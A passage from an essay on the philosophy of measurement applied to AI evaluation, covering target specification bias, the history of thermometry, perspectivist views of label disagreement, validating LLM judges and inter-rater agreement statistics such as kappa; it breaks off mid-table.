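They do not infer that the classes are arbitrary, or that the network understands Mars better when it has fewer classes. They call constructing ground truths a necessary and practical step, and they think it can be done well or badly. They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results, to show how much a score depends on the choices made in constructing the ground truth. They are not strict operationalists either. They ask whether putting the unknown mushrooms in the mushroom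 dataset into the poisonous class introduced errors, so they assume that each mushroom is poisonous or not, whatever its label.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Tal objects to label-matching because a model can match perfectly accurate labels and still be wrong about what its users want to know. Tal calls this target specification bias. The main example dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was helping to develop models to advise doctors on which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Caruana trained a neural network on records of which patients had died, and it did well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time.

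A second program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The researchers asked doctors about this and learned the likely explanation. Doctors knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them.

Suppose that 5% of the asthma patients died after intensive care, but 20% of them would have died with ordinary care. Suppose also that 10% of the other patients died after ordinary care. A model that predicts 5% for the asthma patients and 10% for the others matches the records exactly. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would start with the asthma patients, who need treatment most.

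The death counts were correct, but the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if all patients received the same care, and the records showed who died when patients received different care. More records from the same hospital would have contained the same pattern, and fitting them more closely would have made the advice worse. Better labels would not have helped either, because no hospital has records of what would have happened to the same patients under different care. Researchers have to infer that from existing records and their knowledge of how doctors treated people. An experiment could supply the missing cases only by withholding intensive care from people with asthma.

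Tal considers the reply that machine learning was never meant to predict imaginary situations, so a model that captures the patterns in real data is accurate. Tal answers that this confuses the labels with what the user wants to predict, for which the labels are only a proxy. Tal is right about the doctors, but an administrator who wanted to forecast next year's deaths under the hospital's existing practice could use the same model and records, and this bias would not arise.

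### The conventionalist reply

Conventionalists' best answer draws on the administrator's case. Whether the pneumonia model was biased depends on what someone wanted it to predict, and the data cannot determine that. Bridgman would have said that "risk of death under existing care" and "risk of death under equal care" are two concepts with one name. On this reading, the researchers chose the wrong convention, and Tal has shown how to choose a better one.

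Someone must also decide what "equal care" means. It could mean that all patients go to intensive care, that all stay at home, or that none receive treatment, and each would give a different ranking of risk. Tal accepts that doctors may want several of these predictions, and that patients, administrators and insurers may specify the target differently. Tal recommends consulting them about what the prediction is for, as would a conventionalist.

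The reply succeeds against the view that data determine which question to ask, but it does not support the stronger claim that an agreed procedure settles the answer. Once the doctors have chosen "risk of death if sent home with ordinary care", they do not get to decide that the risk in the example is 20%. They could all agree on a procedure that gives 5%, and it would still be wrong, just as 450 clocks can all run fast. In both cases people have agreed on a definition that no existing procedure fully satisfies, so every procedure could be wrong.

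Much of this view is compatible with realism, since a realist can accept that people choose what to measure. The two views conflict when a label is defined only by the procedure that produces it. If a company says only that a good essay is one its graders pass, it cannot describe a case in which all of its graders are wrong. Once it says what the essays are for, such as teaching readers to solve a certain kind of problem, it can test whether readers learn to solve it, and may find that its graders have been passing essays that don't teach this.

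## The view that accuracy is agreement among instruments that err differently

A company that defines a good essay as one its graders pass has nothing to check the graders against. Coherentists suggest checking them against other instruments, even if none of those is fully trustworthy either. On their view, people can reasonably call a result accurate when several imperfect instruments that err in different ways agree on it, so no instrument has to be right from the start. The philosophers Hasok Chang, Bas van Fraassen and Eran Tal have developed this view since about 2000, mostly from the history of physics. Chang's main example is the thermometer.

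### The coordination problem

Early investigators of heat faced a circular problem, known as the coordination problem. They needed a theory to choose a thermometer, and a thermometer to apply the theory. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, describes the problem in general terms. To infer an unseen quantity X, such as temperature, from a visible quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury, one needs a function X = f(Y), but nobody can test f without knowing X.

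Conventionalists avoid the circle by making f true by definition, while coherentists accept it but deny that it is vicious. Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that coherentists think people answer "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" together, using each answer to improve the other. The circle seems fatal only if one insists on a starting point free of assumptions.

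### From touch to absolute temperature

People first ordered things from cold to hot by touch. They noticed that fluids expand roughly as they feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show that one thing is warmer than another without giving numbers. Thermoscopes sometimes contradicted touch. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019) gives the example of a cave, which feels warmer in winter than in summer but is actually warmer in summer. Investigators accepted the thermoscope's result for caves but kept most of the order they had established by touch. Without that order, they would have had no reason to think a thermoscope responded to heat.

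To put numbers on a thermometer, investigators needed temperatures that anyone could reproduce. Boiling water, which seemed an obvious choice, was not a steady reference. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the boiling points on the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. Investigators eventually found that steam at standard pressure was a steadier reference than boiling water. They could discover this with a thermometer whose scale was arbitrary, because it only had to return to the same mark each time the temperature was the same.

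Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can still disagree between them. If makers mark mercury, alcohol and water thermometers 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then divide the space between the marks into equal degrees, the alcohol thermometer will read 44 and the water thermometer 26 when the mercury thermometer reads 50.

De Luc tried to find the right thermometer fluid by mixing hot and cold water and calculating each mixture's temperature from the proportions. Equal amounts at 0 °C and 100 °C, for example, should give 50 °C. In a mixture that he calculated to be at 40 °C, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury as the closest. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected this assumption because he had a different theory of heat, and he argued that the mixtures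 were hotter than De Luc thought. René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler. Investigators needed an accurate thermometer to choose between the three theories, and that was what De Luc was trying to find.

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault asked whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. He assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time, so a type of thermometer that gives different readings in the same conditions cannot be reliable. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. But two air thermometers that Regnault filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. When he replaced the air in one with a different gas, the two differed by almost 3 degrees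 at about 320 °C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

This test needed no theory of heat, but it did need mercury thermometers, which Regnault had discredited and was working to replace. He used them to find the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his apparatus. According to NYU's notes, this was legitimate because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the final reading, and because mercury thermometers agreed well with air thermometers at moderate temperatures.

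Regnault had not shown that air thermometers were correct. They could all have been wrong by the same amount, and if a second type had passed the test while disagreeing with the air thermometers, he would have had no way to choose between the two.

Around 1850 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature that did not depend on how any particular fluid expands. He first based it on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, then revised it after James Joule's work on energy. His experiments with Joule connected the definition to real gas thermometers. According to *Sensory Measurements* (Barwich and Chang, 2015), investigators then regarded gas readings as only approximately right. They kept using gas thermometers but corrected them against the absolute scale, as they had earlier corrected mercury thermometers against gas ones.

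Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from the previous one and may correct it. The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* quotes him as saying "the foundation is never indubitable, the foundation is provisional". Tal thinks this explains the history better than conventionalism does, because conventionalists treat a change of standard as arbitrary. Regnault's contemporaries had experimental reasons for preferring air, and they kept their existing mercury readings.

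### Where no trusted instrument reaches

Iteration is harder when the old instrument stops working, as a mercury thermometer does in a pottery kiln, where the mercury boils and the glass softens. In the late 18th century, the porcelain maker Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank. Others timed how long a hot object took to cool, weighed the ice it melted or measured how much it warmed cold water. These methods agreed fairly well with one another but not with Wedgwood's, and investigators dropped his. Yet each rival was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", according to NYU's notes, and its main strength was its agreement with the others.

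Barwich and Chang call this mutual grounding. People start with several plausible standards, find a group that agree, and use them provisionally for further work, which may later lead them to change the group. The French physicist Claude Pouillet did something similar when measuring extreme cold. An air thermometer, a thermocouple (which measures temperature electrically) and alcohol thermometers all put the freezing point of mercury at around −40 °C, close to the modern value of about −38.8 °C.

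The case against Wedgwood looks more like a majority vote among methods that were not fully independent. Melting ice and warming water were both ways to measure how much heat an object gives up. If investigators were wrong about how much heat the object holds per degree, both methods would err in the same direction. Wedgwood's critics were right to distrust the clay, but the agreement among their methods was weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests.

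### A range of reasonable values

Metrologists can state results in a way that suits this view, which OIML's vocabulary calls the Uncertainty Approach. It aims to give the range of values that one can reasonably attribute to the measurand, assuming nobody made a mistake in the measurement, rather than to get as close as possible to a true value. More information can narrow the range.

Finding the range requires a model of how the instrument works. Someone measuring a rod, for example, has to allow for how their ruler expands with heat, and for their uncertainty about the ruler's temperature. Metrologists evaluate some parts of the uncertainty statistically, from repeated readings, and others by other means, such as drawing on what they know about the instrument. They then treat both as variances and combine them by the rules of probability, whereas the older Error Approach had no rule for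 combining errors.

In the running example, the judge passes 66% of the answers. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 but knows only that its specificity is between 0.65 and 0.75. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives 56% if the specificity is 0.65 and 63% if it is 0.75. The result of the measurement is therefore a range, and the judge's 66% falls outside it. An evaluator with a different model of the judge would get a different result from the same 660 passes.

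Accuracy in this sense is how closely the values that remain reasonable agree with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this definition does not assume that true values exist, so evaluators can estimate accuracy without access to them. It also gives two conditions that a set of results must meet to count as coherent.

One condition is that the model's assumptions fit background theory about the quantity, which is meant to ensure that the instrument measures what its users intend. Physicists have sometimes had to work without such a theory. Barwich and Chang describe how, in early quantum physics, three methods of measuring kinetic energy gave different results. Physicists could have used classical physics to identify which were wrong, but they had abandoned it and did not yet have a firm replacement. People who evaluate AI systems are often in a similar position.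 They know a little about correctness. For example, a statement and its denial cannot both be correct, so a judge that passes both has failed. But they have hardly any theory of helpfulness to test a judge against.

The other condition is that different instruments, environments and models give consistent results. Consistency is a reason to attribute the result to the object rather than to a quirk of one instrument. If human experts put the true rate at 58% to 64%, their range overlaps with the judge's 56% to 63%, and the condition holds. If the experts put it at 68% to 72%, at least one of the models is wrong, or the judge and the experts are measuring different things.

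When two instruments disagree, it can be hard to tell whether one is in error or they measure different quantities. Tal examined this problem in a doctoral dissertation, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), and Jalloh's *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* (2024) summarises Tal's later answer. To calibrate one instrument against another, people must assume that both measure the same quantity, correct each for its systematic errors and check that the results agree. They cannot justify any of these steps without relying on the other two. An evaluator who sees experts reject an answer that the judge passed can call it the judge's error only by assuming that the judge, like the experts, was grading correctness and not, for instance, how convincing the answer was.

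### Instruments that share a bias

The main objection to coherentism is that instruments can agree and all be wrong. After the judge was corrected against the labeller, both estimated the true rate at 64%, which was four points too high because both had missed the same 40 slips.

Another reason that agreement was worthless is that the evaluator had used the labeller's answers to work out the judge's error rates, so correcting the judge on the same 1,000 answers was bound to reproduce the labeller's figure. Similarly, mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in ice and 100 at the boiling point because their makers had marked them that way. Only their readings between those points could count as evidence of agreement.

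Jalloh adds that instruments may agree wherever people can compare them and diverge elsewhere. A new pressure gauge can match the old one over the old one's whole range and still be wrong at pressures that only the new one reaches. Jalloh's partial solution is to check dimensions, the kinds of quantity that appear in an equation. A length can equal another length but never a mass. If physicists' models of two instruments give quantities with different dimensions, the instruments do not measure the same thing, even if their readings agree. This check doesn't depend on the detailed model of either instrument, but matching dimensions don't prove that two instruments measure the same thing. The check also can't help with AI scores, because a share of correct answers and a share of convincing answers are both numbers without dimensions.

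Coherentists usually reply that agreement is evidence only to the extent that the instruments work on different principles. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated would be circular, because the thermometer relies on mercury expanding. But an experimenter can first check it against a gas thermometer that measures the pressure of gas held at a constant volume. The gas does not expand, so a mistake about thermal expansion would not affect both instruments in the same way.

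Isaac's example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance called a mole. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jiggling of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan used drops of oil to measure the charge of an electron, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by it. The jiggling that Perrin used as evidence interfered with Millikan's measurement by disturbing his drops. Others calculated the constant from the glow of hot bodies and from the blue color of the sky. Early results often agreed only on the order of magnitude, but by 2014 physicists had measured the constant to at least nine significant figures. It is very hard to see how such different methods could share an error that gave the same wrong number.

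According to Isaac, this agreement supports the number, which none of the methods assumed. It does not test in the same way whether matter consists of particles, because all the methods assumed that it does. The same reasoning applies to the 40 slips. If the judge and the labeller both assume that a plausible step is correct, their agreement cannot show whether it is.

Chang holds that truth as correspondence to reality "is beyond our reach", and that scientists make progress by standards internal to their practice, such as consistency and precision. Isaac replies that no choice of standards will make repeated measurements agree more closely unless the part of the world being measured is stable. This seems right about Avogadro's constant, but Isaac limits the argument to numerical measurement, because people can often improve agreement about categories by redrawing them. The Martian terrain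 classifier's score rose this way when its developers merged similar classes. Most labels in AI evaluation are categories, so agreement on them needs closer inspection.

### People as instruments

Iteration may also not work for judgements as it did for temperature. Tal doubted that it would for well-being questionnaires, partly because people's values affect what such a questionnaire ought to measure. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* attributes part of psychology's slow progress to psychologists' failure to acknowledge the circle.

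Barwich and Chang are more optimistic, and use smell as their example. One widely used test has people scratch and sniff 40 samples and identify each odour. Someone who does badly may be unable to smell, or may smell normally but be unable to find the word. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish these two cases. A different test measures whether people change how strongly they sniff when they meet a bad odour. It requires no words, so trouble finding them does not affect the result. If a person fails to identify an odour but sniffs differently in its presence, their nose is probably working.

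### What would count as a different principle in AI

An evaluator can list what might make each of two AI instruments wrong and see which causes appear on both lists. How much the instruments' agreement proves is partly a mathematical question, but the evaluator can rule out some tempting comparisons from the lists alone.

Running one judge with two differently worded prompts is like comparing two mercury thermometers made of different glass. If the verdicts change with the wording, the judge fails Regnault's test. Stable verdicts show that the judge is consistent, but it could still be accepting the same well-written mistakes every time. Judges from two companies differ more, but their developers may have trained them on much of the same public text, including the same popular misconceptions.

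A human expert may know things missing from that text, or look up a source that the judge did not consult. This makes an expert a better check on factual claims than a second judge. On style, the expert's errors are more like the judge's than they appear, because confident prose can mislead both, and developers who train a judge on people's ratings may pass on the raters' tastes.

An executable test works on a different principle. It runs a program and compares its output with the expected one, so elegant code and reassuring comments do not affect the result. The test has its own faults, since it covers only the inputs someone thought of and may expect the wrong output. It is also less independent if the same person writes the tests and grades the programs, because misreading the task would then affect both.

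Suppose the 1,000 answers are programs, and that tests fail 30 of the 40 faulty ones that the labeller and the judge both passed, without failing any correct program. The evaluator doesn't have to assume that the tests are right, because someone can run each of the 30 programs and decide from the output whether the program or the test is at fault. After these corrections, 610 answers are labelled correct instead of 640, and the judge's measured specificity falls from 0.78 to 0.72, close to the true 0.70. This round of iteration changes 30 labels and keeps the other 970. Only another kind of check could find the ten remaining errors.

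A company can test an essay, which can't be run like code, by measuring whether students learn from it. Like the sniffing test, this bypasses the reader's opinion, so a student who liked the style but learned nothing would still fail. But if students do badly on an essay that every grader admired, the company has to decide whether the graders were wrong or were measuring something other than how well it teaches. When two instruments differ more, their agreement is stronger evidence, but it is harder to tell whether a disagreement is an error.

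## The view that some labels have no single right answer

Two people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either being mistaken. Perspectivists, most of whom work in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text), think the same is true of many labels, such as "toxic" and "helpful". They argue that disagreement between raters on these labels is part of what the evaluator set out to measure, and that a reference standard with one label per item discards it.

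### What a majority vote deletes

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early case for this view using medical sentences. Raters chose the relation that each sentence expressed between two marked terms. They all chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence saying that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer from this second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it never says so, and the raters' disagreement revealed that ambiguity.

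Project managers usually respond to disagreement by writing longer guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that this raises agreement without improving the labels, because it forces raters to make choices they may not believe are right. One project spent more than a year on its guidelines, which told raters to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the capital to escape its chaos counts as placing her in the capital.

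Aroyo and Welty go too far when they write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". The relation a sentence expresses depends on how people read it, but whether a drug causes a disease does not. In one of their own examples, what was medically true differed from what the sentence said. Medical experts marked the sentence as saying that haemophilia causes a joint disease because they knew that it does, while raters without medical training saw that the sentence only mentioned a relationship. Aroyo and Welty also report that the crowd was 81% accurate and the experts 79%, figures that make sense only if some answers are wrong.

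Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that a single truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. It often doesn't for questions such as whether a comment is toxic, or whether the reply "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no when someone is asked if everything is okay. Plank calls plausible differences between labels "human label variation" and keeps "error" for things like slips of attention. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the item, the task and the rater as possible sources of variation. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, call the habit of treating all variation as noise a "consensus trap".

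A majority vote can discard a minority's view even when the panel is perfectly representative. Suppose a website has 1,000 users, 100 of whom belong to a religious minority. A remark offends 90 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900, or 13.5% of all users. The majority label is "harmless", and recruiting more raters in the same proportions would not change it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) lists among the movement's main complaints that aggregate labels can misrepresent a population even after diverse recruitment.

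### Facts that depend on people

Such cases do not show that nobody can be wrong about toxicity, although many people infer this and call toxicity "just subjective". The philosopher John Searle's (1995) distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative features of the world helps to show why the inference fails. The mass of a screwdriver is observer-independent. Its being a screwdriver is observer-relative, since it depends on people having made it or using it to drive screws. Smith and Searle (2003), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, discuss a similar contrast between the Earth, which would exist without human institutions, and the state of Utah, which does exist but would not without them.

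Searle separated two meanings of "subjective". A thing is ontologically subjective if it exists only because somebody experiences it or takes an attitude to it. A claim is epistemically subjective if its truth depends on the opinion of the person judging it. A back pain is subjective in the first sense, but "she has a back pain" can be true whatever her doctor thinks. *Just What is Social Ontology?* quotes Searle's later question of how there can be an "epistemically objective set of statements about a reality which is ontologically subjective".

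For a remark in an online chat, the answer starts with the readers. Each reader either takes offence or does not, and that reaction is a fact about the reader, whatever other people think of it. The offensiveness of the remark depends on such facts. To make a claim about it true or false, one has to specify which readers and which circumstances, which philosophers do with a response-dependent definition:

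x is offensive to group G if and only if most members of G would take offence on reading x in conditions C.

The official test for matching colours works in much the same way, with the CIE's standard observer in place of G.

Suppose a games company takes G to be its adult players and C to be reading the remark in the chat where it appeared. It shows the remark that way to a random sample of 400 players, and 280 take offence. An estimated 70% of all its adult players would therefore take offence, give or take about five points. This is good evidence that the remark is offensive to them, and a judge that labels it harmless is very probably wrong. If only 20% of a chess club's members would object, the remark is not offensive to the club, which is consistent with the first result because the two claims are about different people.

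The word "would" matters too. If the company instead pays players to label remarks in a spreadsheet, they may miss the sarcasm, and perhaps only 40% will object. More raters using the same spreadsheet would give the same misleading result. Offensiveness depends on observers, but not on which raters the company hired or how it questioned them. An observer-relative label can therefore be systematically biased in much the same sense as a thermometer reading.

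### One label, or every acceptable label

Sometimes a single rater thinks two labels are equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Evaluators usually make each rater choose one label (forced choice). They can instead ask for every label the rater considers reasonable (a response set).

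Evaluators then have to combine the ratings. Hard aggregation keeps only the winning label or labels, while soft aggregation keeps the share of raters behind each one. Suppose ten people rate a sarcastic remark. Forced to choose, seven pick "not toxic" and three pick "toxic". Four of the seven would also have accepted "toxic", but the three would have accepted nothing else. The same ten people then give four different reference standards:

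| | One label per rater | Every label a rater accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Not toxic | Not toxic and toxic |
| Soft | 70% not toxic, 30% toxic | 70% not toxic, 70% toxic |

The shares in the bottom right cell add up to more than 100% because some raters accept both labels. In the cell above it, a label counts as correct if at least half the raters accept it.

Nobody can work out the right-hand column from the left. Let β be the share of people who chose "not toxic" but would also have accepted "toxic". The share who accept "toxic" is then

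0.3 + 0.7β,

which is 30% if β is 0, 51% if it is 0.3 and 100% if it is 1. A company that hides a remark when at least half its raters accept "toxic" would leave this one up in the first case and hide it in the other two. Even a million forced choices would not tell the company what β is. Guerdan and colleagues proved the general result: forced choices determine the response sets only if the instructions leave no item with two correct labels. Adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both labels are reasonable, is one way to achieve this.

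A well-defined "maybe" lets raters report an ambiguity instead of hiding it, as the rule that put Lewinsky in the capital made them do. This sets it apart from the detailed guidelines that Aroyo and Welty criticised, which it resembles at first.

To find out how much the format matters, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. They prompted the judges in both formats, repeating each item ten times. They then picked the best judge by various measures of agreement with human raters, and checked how well it decided which outputs to filter and estimated how many outputs have some property. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice methods did up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

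The judges differed greatly in how they handled ambiguity, with β ranging from about 0.1 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries. On that task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. Among the forced-choice measures, those that compared soft labels did best, coming close to the response-set method until the human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

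The human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets, using a range of β values like those they found in the judges. This is a weakness because the experiments show only how much damage the forced-choice format could do. The damage with real raters depends on a β that nobody had measured. An evaluator can measure it with fairly little extra labeling. In the simulations, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items worked almost as well as knowing β exactly.

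### Two judges that change places

The format can reverse a ranking. Suppose a company has 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 700 are plainly harmless, 100 are plainly toxic and 200 are sarcastic. Raters think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for the sarcastic replies, but choose "not toxic" when they can give only one. Two judges grade the replies.

| Replies | Raters' forced choice | Labels raters accept | Judge A calls toxic | Judge B calls toxic |
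|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 harmless | Not toxic | Not toxic | 20 | 5 |
| 100 toxic | Toxic | Toxic | 60 | 95 |
| 200 sarcastic | Not toxic | Either | 0 | 150 |

Judge A matches the raters' forced choices on 680 + 60 + 200 = 940 replies, and judge B matches them on 695 + 95 + 50 = 840, so A wins by ten percentage points. If the company counts any label the raters accept as a correct answer, A still gets 940, but B gets 695 + 95 + 200 = 990. B makes far fewer mistakes on the clear cases and lost the first comparison only because it often labeled sarcastic replies differently from the raters.

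Which judge is better, though, depends on what the company wants to hide. If it wants to hide anything that someone could reasonably read as toxic, B makes the right decision on 940 replies and A on 740. If it wants to hide only replies that are toxic on every reasonable reading, A is right on 940 and B on 840. The raters cannot settle which policy to use, because they have already said that both readings are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues would leave that choice to whoever uses the judge.

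More labels cannot settle which reading of an instruction is right either, if they don't show which one the designer meant. In *NL-PAC*, Anahtarci (2026) considers an instruction to label comments "toxic" or "safe" that doesn't mention sarcasm. On one reading, "That was a brilliant move, genius" is a personal attack and so toxic. On a second reading, which counts only literal insults, it is safe. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are toxic on the first reading and safe on the second, and the two readings agree on the rest. A classifier that calls s of the 200 toxic makes 200 − s mistakes on them under the first reading and s under the second. The larger number is at least 100, so the classifier's worst-case error is at least 10%, however many labels it learned from.

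Anahtarci also tried to measure this kind of ambiguity in a small language model, Qwen 2.5–3B. One wording of an instruction produced a positive minimum error, and a paraphrase produced none. The method measures how ambiguous an instruction is to a particular model, and people may find the same instruction more or less ambiguous.

### Datasets that keep every label

If variation is part of the measurand, then the reference for an item can be the whole distribution of its labels. A common way to score a judge against a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the judge's probabilities q match the raters' shares p exactly, and grows as they move apart:

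D = Σ p · ln(p / q).

Suppose 60% of raters call a remark toxic. One judge gives "toxic" a probability of 55%, and another gives it 90%. Both judges match the majority label, but the first has a divergence of about 0.005 from the raters' distribution and the second about 0.31. The second judge's divergence is larger because it gives a probability of only 10% to "not toxic", the label 40% of raters chose.

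Applying this view requires datasets that keep every rater's answer. Aroyo and Welty wrote that in standard practice most examples, often more than 90%, were labeled by only one rater. In their own experiments, the pattern of answers became stable at about 15 raters per sentence. For each pair of sentences in ChaosNLI, from 2020, 100 people labeled whether one sentence follows from the other. DICES, which Lora Aroyo and others released in 2023, has safety ratings from more than 100 people for each of 350 chatbot conversations, along with the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. Plank maintains a public list of such datasets.

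Keeping the individual answers lets researchers study how raters differ. WordSim-353 includes every rater's scores, so Welty and colleagues could examine the spread behind the averages. In another project, researchers grouped the raters of a hate-speech dataset by how similarly they answered, and found patterns that pointed to the raters' social backgrounds. Yet Plank noted that most papers with new methods for learning from varied labels still tested them against a single label per item. Such a test doesn't measure how well a method predicts the variation.

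### Carelessness and ignorance

Some disagreement arises only because raters get tired, misread instructions or click at random to finish sooner. An evaluator who keeps every label also keeps the bad ones.

To catch such raters, Aroyo and Welty recorded each rater's choices for a sentence as a row of ones and zeros and measured how far it was from everyone else's combined choices. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that raters weren't penalized for being given them. They then flagged a rater only if that person consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other rater. They report that these measures were more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers.

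The second condition protects a minority view only if at least two raters hold it. A rater who is alone in sincerely holding a view still looks like someone clicking at random. The opposite mistake is also possible. If several labellers had missed the same 40 plausible slips in the running example, their agreement would have passed the test as a "perspective", even though their answers were wrong regardless of how many people gave them.

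Disagreement between raters can also look like a difference in perspective when some of them are missing a fact. Aroyo and Welty imagine raters who must mark the terrorists mentioned in a text. They say that raters in the 1990s would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero, that those after 2001 would have labelled him a terrorist, and that both labels were valid at the time. Whether he was a "hero" may depend on who is speaking, but whether he had organised attacks by a given date is a matter of record, and a rater who didn't know about them lacked relevant information.

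Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, extend perspectivism to medicine, where raters also disagree a lot. In one study of ovarian tumour slides, pathologists' agreement on the grade was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Basile and colleagues distinguish a weak perspectivism, which collects many labels but may then combine them into one, from a strong form that keeps them all for training and testing. The weak form suits questions such as whether a slide shows cancer, because the patient either has cancer or doesn't. Disagreement is still useful to a doctor as a sign that the slide is hard to read. The grade is less clear-cut, since it depends partly on where pathologists agreed to draw the boundaries.

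Perspectivists admit that they cannot yet reliably separate honest variation from error. Plank says researchers have largely overlooked the problem, and Basile and colleagues say it is an open question when the two can be separated at all. A response-dependent definition at least makes clear what an error would be. For example, a rater who reports offence without having read the remark has misreported their own reaction. If a rater instead says "most players would be fine with this", they are making a prediction that the company can check by asking players.

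### Whose responses count

Somebody also has to choose G and C, since a survey can't determine them. If the games company counts only its current players, it leaves out everyone who quit because of the abuse, so the chat will look less offensive than it did to them.

Perspectivists reply that evaluators who use majority votes also make this choice, usually without noticing. Their G is whoever accepted the work at the pay on offer, and their C is a labelling screen. Basile and colleagues want evaluators to ask whose opinion a model relies on, and to report who the raters were and how they worked. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks single labels avoid the problem, but it doesn't settle which group an evaluator should choose. A detailed distribution of labels from the wrong group is no better than that group's majority vote.

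Treating offensiveness as the result of a poll also conflicts with how people often use the word. Someone who objects to a racist joke usually doesn't mean that most listeners would object. They may know that everyone else in the room laughed, and think those people were wrong. A definition based on the judgment of well-informed and fair-minded observers fits this use better. But then an evaluator has to decide who is fair-minded, and people who disagree about the joke are likely to disagree about that too. The poll definition is easier to measure, and if the company uses it, it should report the result as the share of players who would take offence.

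Even an accurate count of how many people a remark offends doesn't settle whether to hide it. On the website with 1,000 users, the remark offended 13.5% of them, and the site can only hide it or leave it up. The site would leave it up if it hid only what offends a majority of users, but would hide it if the rule were a majority of any large religious group, because 90% of the minority object, compared with 5% of everyone else. A moderator who sees only the label "harmless" would not know about this choice.

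## What agreement and disagreement between raters show

A company that reduces several raters' answers to one label per item usually reports how often the raters agreed, and treats high agreement as evidence that the labels are good. It may then certify an AI judge by how often the judge agrees with those labels. For example, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges of chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. It measured each judge's agreement with a consensus of human raters using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, and reported 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

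### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement flatters raters who give nearly everything the same label. If two people each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that removes this chance agreement:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, but used each label as often as they actually do. Kappa is 0 when the raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

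Cohen's kappa works for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to any fixed number. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) sets out the calculation step by step. For each case, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters pass an answer and the third fails it, one pair out of three agrees. The average share over all cases is Pₒ, and Pₑ comes from how often the whole group uses each label.

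Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. According to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of these measures, alpha is popular because it can handle missing ratings and many kinds of scale. It can also treat four stars versus five as a smaller disagreement than one star versus five. For two raters who use two labels equally often, alpha is almost identical to Cohen's kappa.

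### Two kappas for 90% agreement

Suppose two raters, A and B, grade two sets of 100 answers and agree on 90 in each.

| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both reject | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
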